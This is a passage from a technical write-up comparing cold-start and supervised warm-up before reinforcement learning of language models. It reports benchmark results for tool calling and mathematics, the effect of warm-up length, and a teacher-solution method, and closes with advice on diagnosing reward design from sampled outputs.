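| Model | Berkeley, cold start | Berkeley, warm-up first | API-Bank, cold start | API-Bank, warm-up first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 40.9% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 46.4% | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 39.3% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
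| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 42.5% | 59.1% | 56.8% |

With GRPO, the cold-start models beat the warmed-up models in every comparison, even though the warmed-up models earned higher rewards during training. With PPO, the warmed-up models won five of the eight comparisons. The untrained models already scored between 19% and 42% on the Berkeley leaderboard, and the cold-start runs also had a format reward and partial credit to help them begin. The comparison therefore shows that a warm-up can be unnecessary or harmful when a model can already learn from its own attempts, but it provides little evidence about models that can't.

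Zeng and colleagues varied the warm-up length on Mistral-Small-24B, a larger model. They fine-tuned it on a general instruction dataset in batches of 512 examples, then trained it on mathematics with GRPO. Each score is the highest average over six benchmarks reached within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

| Warm-up steps | Average score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% |
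| 10 | 48.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% |
| 200 | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% |

Accuracy fell mostly on harder problems. GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.0% with no warm-up to 87.7% with 4,000 warm-up steps, while MATH-500 accuracy fell from 70.6% to 52.0%. Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions raised accuracy at first but lowered the accuracy reached after later training. Even ten steps used about 5,000 examples, far more than a model should need to learn a pair of tags, so the results are mainly evidence against long warm-ups.

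The warm-up in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* had the opposite effect. It lasted 25 updates and used 1,410 verified solutions, 29% of them for problems that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. Accuracy on the hard tasks fell from 26.9% to 18.8%. But after reinforcement learning, the model solved 51.6% of the tasks within eight attempts, compared with 44.1% for a model trained without the warm-up. The two runs followed different training schedules, so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference. Still, in both studies, accuracy straight after the warm-up predicted the final result poorly.

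Cai and colleagues combined a very small warm-up with selected training data, using five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled up to 256 attempts per problem and recorded when the first correct one appeared. A teacher model then wrote solutions for 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then ran GRPO on a range of problems that still included enough solvable ones, and repeated the whole process three times.

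The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had slightly lowered it. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed to solve a problem, the trained model solved 226. The total number of unsolved cases after training was 350, so about 38 of them had been solved before. No run used the same choice of problems without the teacher solutions, so the separate contributions of the two are unknown.

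The single-attempt gains warrant more caution. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 17.7% to 63.9%, but Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model without training. Much of the gain may therefore come from the prompt or the answer format. This affects the 256-attempt results less, because the untrained model already solved 94.1% of the problems at least once.

Reading a few hundred sampled outputs can help a designer choose between these changes. If every field is sometimes right but the whole record almost never is, partial credit or shorter records can get training started. If the values are right but the tags are missing, a few dozen formatted examples may be enough. If one field is never right, changing its reward won't help, and the model needs easier prompts or worked solutions that teach the missing step.
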